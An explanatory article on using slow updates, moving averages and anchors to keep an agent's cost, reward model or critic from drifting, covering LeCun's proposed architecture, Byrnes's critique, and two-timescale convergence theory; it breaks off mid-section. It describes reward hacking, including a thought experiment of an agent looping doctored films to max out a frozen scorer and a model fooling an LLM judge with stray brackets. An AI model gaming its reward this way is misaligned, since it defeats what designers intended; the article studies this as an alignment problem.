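# Slow updates as a way to keep an agent's reward, cost or critic stable

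## Agents with a separate scoring component, and three meanings of "stable"

Many machine-learning systems contain several parts that learn at the same time, and engineers often make one part change more slowly than the others. They give it smaller updates, keep a delayed copy of it, or shrink its updates as training goes on. Usually the aim is to make training less erratic. But some of these systems are agents, which choose actions in pursuit of an objective, and some agents have a separate part that scores how well things are going. If that part changes, the agent ends up pursuing something else. Updating it slowly may be an easy way to prevent this. How much protection that gives depends on what the scoring part takes as input, what causes it to change, and what "stable" means.

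### The parts of an agent

A robot vacuum cleaner could plan its routes using three parts. Its *policy* chooses actions, such as turning left, going under the sofa or returning to the charger. Its *world model* predicts the results of actions, for instance that ten more minutes of cleaning would leave the battery flat in the far bedroom. Its *scoring component* assigns a number to each situation, taking into account dirt on the floor, collisions and a flat battery. The policy proposes a route, the world model predicts where it leads, and the scoring component rates the predicted result. After evaluating a few hundred routes this way, the robot follows the one with the best rating.

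The *designated component* is the scoring part, which rates states or behaviour and which the designers want to keep stable. The rest of the robot should change. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, needs to update its map of the flat. If its penalty for dirt faded over the months, that would be worse than an outdated map, and its owner might not notice for some time because the robot's own score would keep improving.

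The designated component has several names, which differ in meaning. A *reward* is a number that is higher for better outcomes. A *cost* is lower for better outcomes, so minimising a cost c is the same as maximising the reward −c, and researchers use either. Both rate the present moment. A *critic* is a learned estimate of the future reward or cost that follows from a state or action. Suppose that a fall down the stairs has a cost of 10, and that the robot stands near the top step, where half of its runs end in a fall. The cost at that moment is 0, but the critic's estimate should be 5. If the policy improves so that the robot keeps away from the edge, the correct estimate drops towards 0, and a critic that still gave 5 would be out of date.

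A *reward model* is a learned function that supplies the reward itself. Engineers use one when nobody can write the reward as a formula, as with a tidy room or a helpful answer. People grade or compare examples, and engineers train a network to reproduce their judgements. Experience can correct a critic's mistakes, because the agent eventually observes the costs that the critic predicted. But a faulty reward model also corrupts the agent's experience, because it produces every reward the agent receives.

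### A fixed cost and a trainable critic

Yann LeCun proposed an architecture, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, that divides the scoring component in two and gives the halves opposite rules about learning. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set it out as a position paper, so it is a design and not a tested system. The agent has a perception module, a world model, an actor (which contains the policy), a short-term memory, a cost module, and a "configurator" that adjusts the other modules for the task at hand. The cost module outputs a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. That number is a sum:

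C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here s is the state of the world as the perception module represents it, or a future state that the world model predicts. IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which is hard-wired and cannot be trained. For a robot, LeCun would include physical overload, dangerous heat and low energy reserves, and perhaps social terms, such as a cost for the pain of people nearby. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the same design, adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. TC is the trainable cost. In slides for a colloquium that spring, LeCun (2022) called it equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards.

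The trainable critic learns from the fixed intrinsic cost. As the agent acts and plans, the intrinsic cost module stores states in memory with their costs. Training later retrieves the state at some time τ and the intrinsic cost at a later time τ + δ, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between TC(s at τ) and IC(s at τ + δ). If the critic's estimates drift, training on the next batch of stored costs corrects them. An *anchor* is a reference that corrects a component and does not change as the agent learns, and the intrinsic cost is meant to be one. The correction is only as reliable as the stored states, some of which the world model predicted during planning and the agent never observed.

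LeCun wants the critic to change. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people on a person. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay as the designers left it, to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He has kept to this idea, and in later remarks reported by Crest Africa he compares hard-wired objectives to animal instincts.

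He doesn't derive the danger, but a simple example shows it. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's cost for dirt is θ times the amount of dirt, and training adjusts both θ and the policy to reduce the cost. Cleaning the floor lowers the cost, but so does lowering θ, which is much easier, and every update pushes θ down. If θ is fixed, only cleaning can lower the cost.

The intrinsic cost in LeCun's design is only partly immutable, however. It is a weighted sum of terms, u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) and so on. The terms are immutable, but the configurator sets the weights so that the agent can attend to different subgoals at different times. A configurator that set the weight on collisions to zero would switch that drive off without altering the collision term. Meta AI's preview lists how to build and train the configurator among the open problems. The input s is the other gap in immutability, and it was central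 to a dispute about the paper.

### Is "immutable" just very slow?

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected mainly that LeCun never says what code should go into the intrinsic cost to make an agent kind or controllable. A commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes latent variables as input rather than raw video. These are the internal numbers in which the perception module and the world model encode what is going on. Byrnes granted that this might make one of the problems he had raised milder, but asked how the design could work at all when the latent variables keep changing as the agent learns and the cost that uses them is supposed to be immutable.

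Suppose the perception module encodes "a person nearby is in pain" in the seventh number of its output, and the designers fix a cost function that penalizes the seventh number. After more training, the twelfth number encodes that information instead, so the cost function now penalizes something else even though its formula hasn't changed.

Designers of current systems can avoid the difficulty by freezing the perception side as well. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses a frozen encoder to turn camera images into latent variables, so the inputs to the cost keep their meaning. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps training the encoder and the predictor while the agent plans. Its cost is the squared distance between a predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image, so changes to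 the encoder also change the cost. These changes did no visible harm. Planning success nearly doubled on object shapes absent from training, and a decoder trained on the original latent variables could still turn the updated ones into recognisable pictures. But each episode lasted at most 30 rounds of planning, with one small update per round, and every episode started from the same stored model, so shifts in the encoder had no chance to build up. The result is reassuring about light adaptation over minutes, but it leaves Byrnes's question open for an agent that learns continuously.

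Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of the post, replied to Byrnes that mutability is a spectrum. He wrote that an immutable module can always be seen as one that learns very slowly, as engineers train and select new versions of a system. He added that designers could slow the world model too, so that the critic, the tools for inspecting the system and people's understanding of it could keep up with changes in the world model's representations. He had in mind very little change in the upper levels of the world model over any five-year interval.

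This is a conjecture from a forum comment, with no experiment or proof behind it. It is useful because it states outright an assumption that much engineering practice might encourage, that a component updated slowly enough is as good as a fixed one. The vacuum cleaner example gives a reason to doubt this. If each update lowers θ by 0.001, a penalty that starts at 1 is gone after 1,000 updates. If the updates are ten times smaller, it is gone after 10,000. Unless something else counteracts the updates, the penalty survives indefinitely only if the update rate is exactly zero.

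Leventov's version does include a corrective mechanism, human review. The component changes between versions, "very slowly, with governance and caution", which means that people inspect each new version before accepting it. An optimiser with a small learning rate includes no such inspection. If his proposal worked, it might be more because of the inspection than the slow pace.

His suggestion about the world model comes closer to answering Byrnes's question, since the problem began with changes in the cost's inputs. Slower changes are easier to track, but tracking them requires refitting the cost to the new representation, which strict immutability rules out. The proposal therefore amounts to replacing the immutable cost with one that learns slowly from some trustworthy source of labels, and much then depends on that source.

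### Four ways to slow a component down

Engineers have four common techniques for making one component lag behind the *fast learner*, the component that they update at the higher rate.

- **Separate learning rates** give each component its own step size; Wang and colleagues, for example, use 0.00001 for the encoder and 0.0005 for the predictor, a ratio of 50.
- **Target networks** are delayed copies of a critic, which supply the values that the critic trains towards, so that those values do not jump with every update.
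- **EMA teachers** are networks whose parameters are an exponential moving average of another network's parameters, and which supply the training targets for that other network, the student.
- **Annealed schedules** shrink the learning rate, or the share of new parameters that enters an average, over the course of training and usually towards zero.

Engineers adopted these techniques mostly to make learning work, rather than to protect an agent's objective. The difference matters most for target networks and EMA teachers, which have no objective of their own and follow the fast learner with a delay. A component with its own small learning rate can have its own training signal, though that signal may be a poor one.

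### Smoothness, convergence and fidelity

People who call a component stable may mean any of three properties, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

*Smoothness* means that the component's score for each input in a fixed test set changes by no more than some small amount from one update to the next. All four techniques aim at this, and an engineer can check it directly. Smoothness limits how fast a score changes, but not how far it can move in total. A score that runs from 0 to 1 and moves by at most 0.001 per update can still cross its whole range in 1,000 updates.

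*Convergence* means that the component's score for each fixed input approaches some final value as training continues. That value can be anything, so a dirt penalty that falls to zero and stays there has converged.

*Fidelity* means that the component still scores what it was meant to score. Checking it requires comparing the scores with a standard outside the component. For a critic, that standard is the cost that actually follows under the present policy. For a cost or reward model, it is what the designers intended. Byrnes puts the test for the cost in roughly those terms in a footnote, asking whether the intrinsic cost rises and falls with how far the agent is doing what it was supposed to do. He asks separately whether a plan's appeal to the agent tracks the intrinsic cost to be expected from it, which is fidelity for the critic. A critic can have fidelity when the cost does not, because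 it may perfectly predict a badly designed cost.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are considered. A reward model can agree with human judges on every example they graded and still fail in situations that only a more capable policy would reach. A critic sometimes has to change to stay faithful. The estimate of 5 at the top of the stairs was right for the clumsy robot but wrong for the careful one, so freezing the critic would have kept it smooth and settled while its error grew.

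Byrnes describes a thought experiment in which a cost function has complete smoothness and convergence but fails on fidelity. To work out how LeCun's social drives might be implemented, he imagines people watching video from a robot's cameras and grading each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers combine the grades into one score, train a network to predict it, freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost. The agent then discovers that films of happy people also earn good scores. It starts making its own films, finds while editing them that certain manipulations of texture push the score far above anything a real scene produces, and plays those films on a loop.

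Nobody has built this agent, and how readily a real one would find such films depends on how widely it searches. But the weakness it would exploit is real, because trained networks do give wildly wrong outputs on inputs that a person or a search procedure has selected for that effect. The scoring network's parameters never change during the story. Its change per step is zero and it settled when it was installed, yet its scores on the doctored films have nothing to do with anyone's joy. A slower learning rate could not have helped, because the learning rate was zero from the start.

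## A slow copy worked through with numbers

Unlike the frozen network in Byrnes's thought experiment, most slow components move. How far they move depends on how they follow the fast learner and on what changes the fast learner. For an exponential moving average (EMA), a little algebra gives the exact distance.

### What averaging does to noise and to a trend

Let x be one parameter of the fast learner and y the same parameter in the slow copy. After each training step t, the EMA rule sets

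y(t) = m·y(t − 1) + (1 − m)·x(t)

The momentum m is the weight on the old copy, and ε = 1 − m is the update rate. With m = 0.999, each step replaces a thousandth of the copy with the fast learner's current value. Substituting the rule into itself shows what the copy contains after T steps:

y(T) = m^T·y(0) + (1 − m)·[x(T) + m·x(T − 1) + m²·x(T − 2) + … + m^(T−1)·x(1)]

The copy is a weighted average of all the values x has had, with less weight on older ones, plus a remnant of the starting copy. At m = 0.999, the weight on the starting copy falls to a half after 693 steps and to about 0.000045 after 10,000. If the slow copy began as a carefully checked reward model, then after 10,000 steps it will resemble that model only if the fast learner has stayed close to that model.

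Engineers use averaging because it suppresses noise. Say x has a fixed true value plus an independent random error at each step, with variance σ². Multiplying an error by a weight w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent errors add up, so in the long run the variance of y is

(1 − m)²·(1 + m² + m⁴ + …)·σ² = (1 − m)²/(1 − m²)·σ² = (1 − m)/(1 + m)·σ²

At m = 0.999 the factor is about 0.0005, which makes the standard deviation about 45 times smaller, provided the errors are independent. If each error is instead 99% of the previous error plus a new random part, the standard deviation is only about 3.3 times smaller, because neighbouring values of x have nearly the same error.

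A trend behaves differently. Let x rise by c at every step, so that x(t) = ct, and try a solution in which y climbs the same line L steps late, y(t) = c(t − L). Putting both into the EMA rule gives

t − L = m(t − 1 − L) + (1 − m)t, and so L = m/(1 − m)

For m = 0.999 the copy runs 999 steps late, but it climbs at the full speed c. Averaging removes none of the trend.

In real training, x usually has both jitter and a trend. If x jitters with a standard deviation of 1 and also rises by 0.001 per step, the rise is too small to see by comparing one step with the next. After 10,000 steps, the underlying value of x has risen by 10 and y has risen by about 9. The trend is easier to see in y, where the jitter has a standard deviation of only 0.022.

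| Momentum m | Reduction in independent noise (standard deviation) | Lag behind a trend | Weight on the starting copy after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14-fold | 99 steps | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 45-fold | 999 steps | 0.000045 |
| 0.9999 | 141-fold | 9,999 steps | 0.37 |

The 0.37 in the last row reflects the length of the run rather than protection. After 100,000 steps, that weight also falls to about 0.000045.

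### When the fast learner is tied to its own copy

So far the slow copy has not influenced the fast learner. In many systems, though, training penalises the fast learner for departing from the copy. This looks like a safeguard, since the penalty keeps the fast learner closer to the copy.

The robot vacuum cleaner's cost for dirt was θ times the amount of dirt, and training pushed θ down. Its designers might respond by keeping two versions of θ: a fast one that training adjusts, and a slow copy that the robot uses for planning. They also add a term that pulls the fast version towards the slow one. Let x and y now stand for how much of the penalty each version has lost. Both start at 0, and a value of 1 means that the penalty is gone. At each step,

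x ← x − a(x − y) + g

y ← y + ε(x − y)

Here a is the strength of the pull and g is the push from training, which always has the same size and direction. (Both lines use the values from before the step, which makes the lag 1/ε = 1,000 steps instead of 999.) Subtracting the second line from the first gives a rule for the gap d = x − y:

d ← (1 − a − ε)·d + g

The gap stops changing when d = g/(a + ε). Since y moves by ε times the gap, its speed from then on is

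εg/(a + ε) per step

and x moves at the same speed. Neither x nor y appears in this expression, so the speed doesn't fall as they get further from where they started.

With a = 0.1, ε = 0.001 and g = 0.01, the gap comes within 1% of its final value, 0.099, after about 45 steps. After 10,000 steps the slow copy has lost 0.99 of the penalty and the fast version has lost 1.09, so the fast version now slightly rewards dirt. An engineer who monitored only the gap would miss this change, because the gap stays near 0.099 after the first 45 steps.

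The pull fails because y, the value it pulls x towards, is itself moving towards x. In the weighted average (εx + ay)/(a + ε), the pull of y on x and the movement of y towards x cancel, so only the outside push changes the average, by εg/(a + ε) each step. If the push were random, with a typical size of 0.01 and no preferred direction, the average would typically move about 0.01 in 10,000 steps, because random steps add up only as the square root of their number. A sustained push of the same size in one direction moves it a hundred times further in the same number of steps.

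Halving ε to 0.0005 roughly halves the speed, so the slow copy takes about 20,100 steps to lose the whole penalty instead of about 10,100. Doubling the pull, a, has almost the same effect, but neither change limits how much of the penalty is eventually lost.

### Freezing or anchoring the copy

Setting ε to zero freezes the slow copy. The fast version then settles where the pull balances the push, at a distance of g/a = 0.1 from the copy. Freezing also prevents any improvement in the copy, including corrections the designers would have wanted.

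An anchor is a compromise. The copy still follows the fast learner, but a second pull of relative strength b draws it back towards its starting value y0:

y ← y + ε(x − y) + εb(y0 − y)

At rest neither x nor y changes. The rule for x then requires x − y = g/a, and the rule for y requires x − y = b(y − y0). Together they give

y − y0 = g/(ab)

With b = 0.5, the slow copy stops after losing 0.2 of the penalty, and the fast version stops after losing 0.3. The anchor sets how far the copy drifts. The update rate ε doesn't change that distance, because it multiplies both pulls on y, but it does change how long the drift takes. The copy covers half the distance in about 1,400 steps at ε = 0.001, and in about 13,900 at ε = 0.0001.

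| Slow copy | Penalty lost after 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, ε = 0.001 | 0.99 | 9.90 | no limit |
| Follows, ε = 0.0005 | 0.50 | 4.97 | no limit |
| Follows, ε = 0.0001 | 0.10 | 1.00 | no limit |
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchored, ε = 0.001, b = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Anchored, ε = 0.0001, b = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

A short test could mislead the designers, because at 10,000 steps the slowest unanchored copy has lost 0.10 while the faster anchored one has lost 0.20. By 100,000 steps the unanchored copy has lost everything.

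An anchor can also be too weak. With b = 0.05, the copy would stop at 2, long after the penalty had disappeared, so the designers need to know roughly how large g is.

The anchor could instead act on the fast learner, by subtracting c(x − x0) from its update, where x0 is its starting value. The slow copy then catches up completely, and both settle at a distance g/c from the start, which is 0.2 for c = 0.05. The pull between the two versions is then zero, so only the anchor keeps the fast learner from drifting further.

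### When the pressure runs out by itself

A system needs no anchor if the push falls to zero at an acceptable point. For example, the constant g could be replaced by a push that starts at 0.01 and weakens in proportion to the distance left, reaching zero at x = 1. With the same a and ε = 0.001, the slow copy covers half the distance in about 7,700 steps, and both versions settle at 1.

Training moves a critic that learns from observed costs toward the correct estimate. At the top of the stairs, where the correct estimate for the clumsy robot was 5, training raises a lower estimate and lowers a higher one, and at 5 the changes average out to zero. Slow updating does no lasting harm in this case, because the data determine the final estimate and the update rate affects only how long the critic takes to reach it.

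The dirt penalty is different. The push on θ is proportional to the amount of dirt, so it continues for as long as the floor is less than perfectly clean. If the designers stop θ from going below zero, it will settle at zero. (A momentum schedule that shrinks ε fast enough can also halt the drift, wherever the copy happens to be at the time.)

### Moving references in image and language models

A version of this problem arises when researchers fine-tune image and language models with reinforcement learning. They usually train the policy to maximise the reward minus β times a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a *reference*, normally an earlier copy of the policy. This penalty is part of each output's training score, so moving the reference changes the score.

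*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses an EMA of the policy as the reference, and near the current parameters its equations reduce to the two-line model above. The pull a corresponds to αβλ and the push g to α times the reward gradient, where α is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the output probabilities react when the parameters move in a given direction. The paper proves that the gap settles if αβλ is less than 1 plus the momentum, which is the same as a + ε < 2. It calls this the stability condition, but the condition covers only the gap. The formula for the policy's own parameters contains a term that grows with the number of steps, and its growth per step is again εg/(a + ε).

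Zhang and Ba want the policy to move away from its starting point. They train on mathematics and search tasks, where they consider the rewards reliable, and they keep a KL penalty because full fine-tuning collapsed without one. On seven question-answering datasets, switching from a fixed reference to an EMA reference raised a small model's average score from 31.2% to 34.8%.

With an unreliable reward, the same freedom to travel is a danger. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, show how it builds up in an image generator. For a given reference, the policy that maximises reward r minus the KL penalty is

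p_new(image) ∝ p_ref(image)·exp(r/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". If the new policy then becomes the reference for the next round, the exponents add up, and after K rounds

p_K(image) ∝ p_0(image)·exp(K·r/β)

Suppose two images are equally likely at the start, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 1. After one round, the higher-scoring image is 1.1 times as likely as the other. After 10 rounds it is 2.7 times as likely, and after 100 rounds about 22,000 times. If the reward has a flaw, the policy ends up producing whatever images score higher because of it. The derivation assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that every round reaches its exact optimum.

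An EMA reference moves only part of the way toward the current policy at each update. Zhu and colleagues say that this slows the growth of the tilt, but that the tilt still tends to accumulate unless something ties the policy to the initial model. They don't prove this, but the linear model leads to the same conclusion and also gives the rate at which the tilt grows.

The experiments show both effects in a generator rewarded for legible text in its pictures. When the reference followed the policy quickly, the generator learned faster, but its divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and its pictures collapsed into plain lettering on flat backgrounds. Slowing the reference helped, although the main runs lasted at most 720 optimiser steps, which is a short time for distinguishing slow drift from no drift.

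They also added a second KL penalty that pulls the policy towards the original model, which corresponds to the anchor of strength c. A stronger anchor slowed learning but usually produced better-looking pictures. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference and no such anchor, scored 0.97 for legible text but −0.81 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences not used in training. The original generator and the anchored method of Zhu and colleagues both scored 0.87 on ImageReward. The two training methods differ in more than the anchor, so adding the anchor to DiffusionNFT itself is a more direct test. In that test, on a task about composing objects correctly, the reward stayed high and fewer pictures had blank white backgrounds.

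### Resets, and a result the algebra misses

Another way to move a reference is to freeze it for a few hundred steps and then replace it with the current policy. In the linear model, x settles g/a beyond the frozen copy, and each reset moves the copy up to x. After k rounds, x is kg/a from where it started. A single run with a frozen copy and a pull of a/k would end at the same point.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues derive the same equivalence for language models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Training for k rounds with penalty weight β, resetting the reference between rounds, has the same best policy as one run against the original reference with weight β/k. A penalty that looks strong in each round can therefore be weak overall, and one might expect the policy to exploit its reward model as badly over the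 k rounds as in the single run.

An experiment tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. A small reward model supplied the training reward, and a larger "gold" model stood in for the true reward. One run used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.06 with no resets. At step 1,200, where the two runs were expected to match, their training rewards were similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

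They then tuned β for each method and used the gold model to compare the results with reference summaries. Resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1% and helped two other models. The win rate of a fourth, the larger of two Qwen models, fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. On a second task, following general instructions, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty for only one of three model sizes.

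The equivalence applies to the best possible policy in each case, not to how training gets there. To test whether a gradually weaker penalty was enough, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference and used β/i in round i. This did better than a constant penalty but not as well as resets. Their explanation is that after the reward levels off in each round, further training moves the policy to a flatter region, where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward. In their measurements, the small reward model's errors on the policy's current summaries fell at the same time. The next round starts from that region, and the penalty keeps the policy near it. Their supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, which language models don't have, so the explanation depends mainly on the measurements.

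A moving reference can thus take a policy further from its start and still leave it better by the true standard. The reward model was held fixed throughout, so this doesn't show that a reward model could safely drift in the same way.

### What a linear model leaves out

A single number x can only take one path to any given value, but a neural network can reach the same training reward with many different parameter settings. The resets seem to have helped by leading to better settings.

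The pull also varies with direction. In Zhang and Ba's equations it depends on λ, an average over the training prompts. A parameter change that matters only for other prompts has a λ close to zero, so the KL penalty barely resists it. With a = 0 in the linear model, both versions eventually move at the full speed g, which is 0.01 per step in the example, about a hundred times faster than before. This could matter a good deal for fidelity, because the penalty gives the least protection to behaviour that training doesn't sample.

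The other large simplification is that the push is constant. In one experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model learned to fool a language-model judge with stray brackets and invented tags, and the gradient grew as the cheating began. An anchor can fail if the push strengthens with distance. If g rises by 0.02 for every unit that x has moved, the anchor with b = 0.5 stops the slow copy at 0.5 instead of 0.2. If g rises by 0.04 per unit, the copy has no stable resting point, and with a smaller ε it still drifts away, only more slowly.

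## Actor-critic learning with two learning rates

A slow copy follows the fast learner because it has no training signal of its own. In many agents the policy and the critic also learn at different rates, but each has its own signal. The critic learns to predict costs, and the policy learns to lower them. A 1997 theorem covers the long-run behavior of two such parts when they influence each other. Under its conditions, the fast part keeps up with the slow one, but the slow part may still change a lot.

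### Two coupled updates

*Stochastic approximation* is the study of algorithms that adjust numbers step by step using noisy data. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed a version with two sets of numbers. If x is the fast part and y the slow part, the updates are

x(n + 1) = x(n) + α(n)·[F(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

y(n + 1) = y(n) + β(n)·[G(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

F and G are the average directions in which the data push each part, and both can depend on x and y. The step sizes α(n) and β(n) shrink towards zero, though slowly enough that either part could still travel any distance. β(n) shrinks faster, so that

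β(n)/α(n) → 0

With α(n) = 1/n^0.6 and β(n) = 1/n, for example, the ratio is 0.063 after 1,000 steps and 0.004 after a million.

The robot at the top of the stairs fits this form. Let y be the probability that a run ends in a fall, which has a cost of 10, and let x be the critic's estimate of the cost. After each run, the critic moves its estimate towards the observed cost, which averages 10y, so F = 10y − x. Suppose also that the policy becomes more careful in proportion to the estimate, with G = −x/10.

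The theorem in its usual form has four main conditions:

- F and G are smooth enough that a small change in x or y changes them by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The noise has an average of zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than the squares of x and y.
- x and y stay bounded.
- If y stopped moving, x would settle at a single value x*(y) from any starting point, and x*(y) varies smoothly with y.

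Two conclusions then hold with probability 1. The gap x(n) − x*(y(n)) goes to zero, so the fast part ends up tracking its equilibrium. And the slow part follows the averaged equation

dy/dt = G(x*(y), y)

to that equation's limit set, which means the points where its solutions end up. The limit set can be a cycle, in which case y never settles. If every solution ends at one stable point y*, then y converges to y* and x converges to x*(y*).

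In the stairs example, x*(y) = 10y and the averaged equation is dy/dt = −y. The probability of a fall and the critic's estimate both go to zero.

### How far the slow part travels

Researchers often call the slow part "quasi-static", meaning that y hardly moves while x settles, so they can analyse x as if y were constant. Over a longer time, y can move a great deal. For example, if β stays at 0.001 and the fall probability starts at 0.5, no step changes the probability by much more than 0.0005, but after 5,000 steps it is about 0.003.

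This result helps on the stairs, but the same theorem also covers the dirt penalty θ, which training lowers in proportion to the dirt on the floor. Suppose θ updates slowly, the policy updates quickly, and the best policy for a given θ leaves an amount of dirt 1/(1 + θ). The designers don't let θ fall below zero, so everything stays bounded, and the policy has time to adapt to each value of θ. The averaged equation is dθ/dt = −1/(1 + θ), so a penalty that starts at 1 reaches zero at t = 1.5, or after 1,500 steps at β = 0.001. Learning converges, but the resulting robot has no penalty for leaving dirt.

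The unanchored slow copy from the linear model fails the boundedness condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Its fast equilibrium is x*(y) = y + g/a, and the averaged equation is dy/dt = g/a. With an anchor of strength b the theorem does apply, and the averaged equation is

dy/dt = g/a − b(y − y0)

The slow rate does produce smoothness. Faizal and Borkar (2023), in *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, studied the errors that remain around the limiting paths. After suitable rescaling, the fast part's errors behave like a diffusion, a process driven by continual random shocks, while the slow part's errors follow an ordinary differential equation with no random term. Borkar's theorem also concerns infinite time, so it gives no bound on how long good tracking takes. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, has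 since derived convergence rates for the same algorithm.

### Why the critic usually takes the larger steps

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the policy the *actor*, and an *actor-critic* algorithm trains it together with a critic. *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Konda, 1997) treats these algorithms as a case of stochastic approximation in which the critic updates quickly and the actor updates slowly.

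The reason is that a critic's correct answer depends on the policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, start from a formula for the way the long-run average cost J changes with each policy parameter w_i:

∂J/∂w_i = Σ η(s, u)·Q(s, u)·ψ_i(s, u)

The sum runs over all states s and actions u. η(s, u) is how often the agent takes action u in state s, and Q(s, u) is the expected future cost of doing so, above the average. ψ_i(s, u) is the derivative with respect to w_i of the logarithm of the policy's probability of taking u in s. All three change when the policy changes.

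The formula also shows that the critic has little to learn. If a robot has 10,000 combinations of state and action but only five policy parameters, the actor needs only five weighted sums of Q. A critic that fits Q as well as possible with five coefficients, one for each ψ_i, gives exactly the same sums as the true Q. Such a critic can therefore be right for improving the policy but wrong about many particular states, so designers could not rely on it to rate single situations outside the agent.

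The critic updates its coefficients by *temporal-difference learning*, which compares its prediction at one step with the observed cost plus its prediction at the next step. The ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's goes to zero. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* that the critic's coefficients stay bounded and that, even if the policy keeps changing, their distance from the values they would reach under a frozen policy goes to zero.

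The guarantee for the actor is weaker. For one type of critic, the gradient of the average cost comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, but the theorem doesn't rule out large gradients in between. If the actor's parameters stay bounded, the gradient goes to zero. In practice, this usually means a local minimum, which may not be the best policy. For a less noisy type of critic, which discounts older steps in its updates, the proof only shows that the gradient repeatedly falls below some small level, which depends on how heavily the critic discounts those steps.

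The proofs also assume that the agent can't get stuck. In the finite version, there must be a state that the agent reaches within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed positive probability, wherever it starts and whichever policies it uses. A robot vacuum cleaner that could get permanently stuck under a sofa would violate this assumption.

### Keeping both parts bounded

Boundedness is the least satisfying condition because it assumes something close to what one would like to prove, such as that a cost will not grow without limit. Designers can enforce it by clipping the parameters to a fixed range. Konda and Tsitsiklis use a milder method, shrinking the actor's steps in proportion when the critic's coefficients become large.

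*The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) derived boundedness from the equations for algorithms with a single rate. The method examines how the average update behaves when the iterates are very large. For example, if the average update is 5 − x and x is a million, the 5 is negligible and the update is approximately −x, which moves x back towards zero. If the updates approximated in this way always lead back to zero, the iterates stay bounded. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Deb, Ganesh and Bhatnagar, 2021) later gave conditions for boundedness and convergence with any number of rates, and covered a constrained problem that uses three.

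Noise was the remaining difficulty. An agent's successive observations are not independent, because where a robot is now depends on where it was a second ago. This is *Markovian* noise. *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise* (2015) proved convergence for two rates with such noise, but simply assumed boundedness. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove it, without clipping and without confining the noise to a limited range. Their key step is an inequality that ties the fast part to the history of the slow part:

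‖x(n)‖ ≤ K·(1 + the largest ‖y(i)‖ for i ≤ n)

Earlier proofs compared x with the value of y at the same step, a relationship that is harder to prove. Once the slow part limits the size of the fast part, the remaining step is to show that the slow part is bounded. The paper applies the result to a method for estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy collected.

The new theorem offers limited help to someone who wants to keep a cost in place. The constant K depends on the particular run, so nobody can compute a limit in advance. A bounded cost can also still change, as when a dirt penalty falls from 1 to 0. The proof also assumes that the distant view of the slow equation leads back to zero. This assumption fails in the linear model with a constant push and no anchor, where the distant view is dy/dt = 0 and there is no pull in any direction. It holds when an anchor is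 added, because the distant view is then dy/dt = −by. The theorem therefore covers systems that already contain a restoring force.

Mahadevan and colleagues draw the noise from a Markov chain with a single long-run distribution. This suits learning from data that a fixed policy gathers, but it is a further limit for agents that learn from their own behaviour, because the distribution of their data changes when their behaviour does. Konda and Tsitsiklis allow for this change, but their critic is linear in its coefficients.

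### Giving the critic the smaller steps

Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, asked what happens if the rates are the other way round. With a fast critic, learning resembles *policy iteration*, in which one works out the full future cost of the current policy, improves the policy, and repeats. With a slow critic and a fast actor, it resembles *value iteration*, which updates the estimate V(s) for each state directly:

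V(s) ← the minimum over actions of [cost + γ × expected V(next state)]

Here γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later costs less weight. If the best action always has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.9, the correct value is 10. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, and the error shrinks by a tenth each round. The fast actor does the minimising by shifting probability to the actions that have the lowest estimated cost under the current V.

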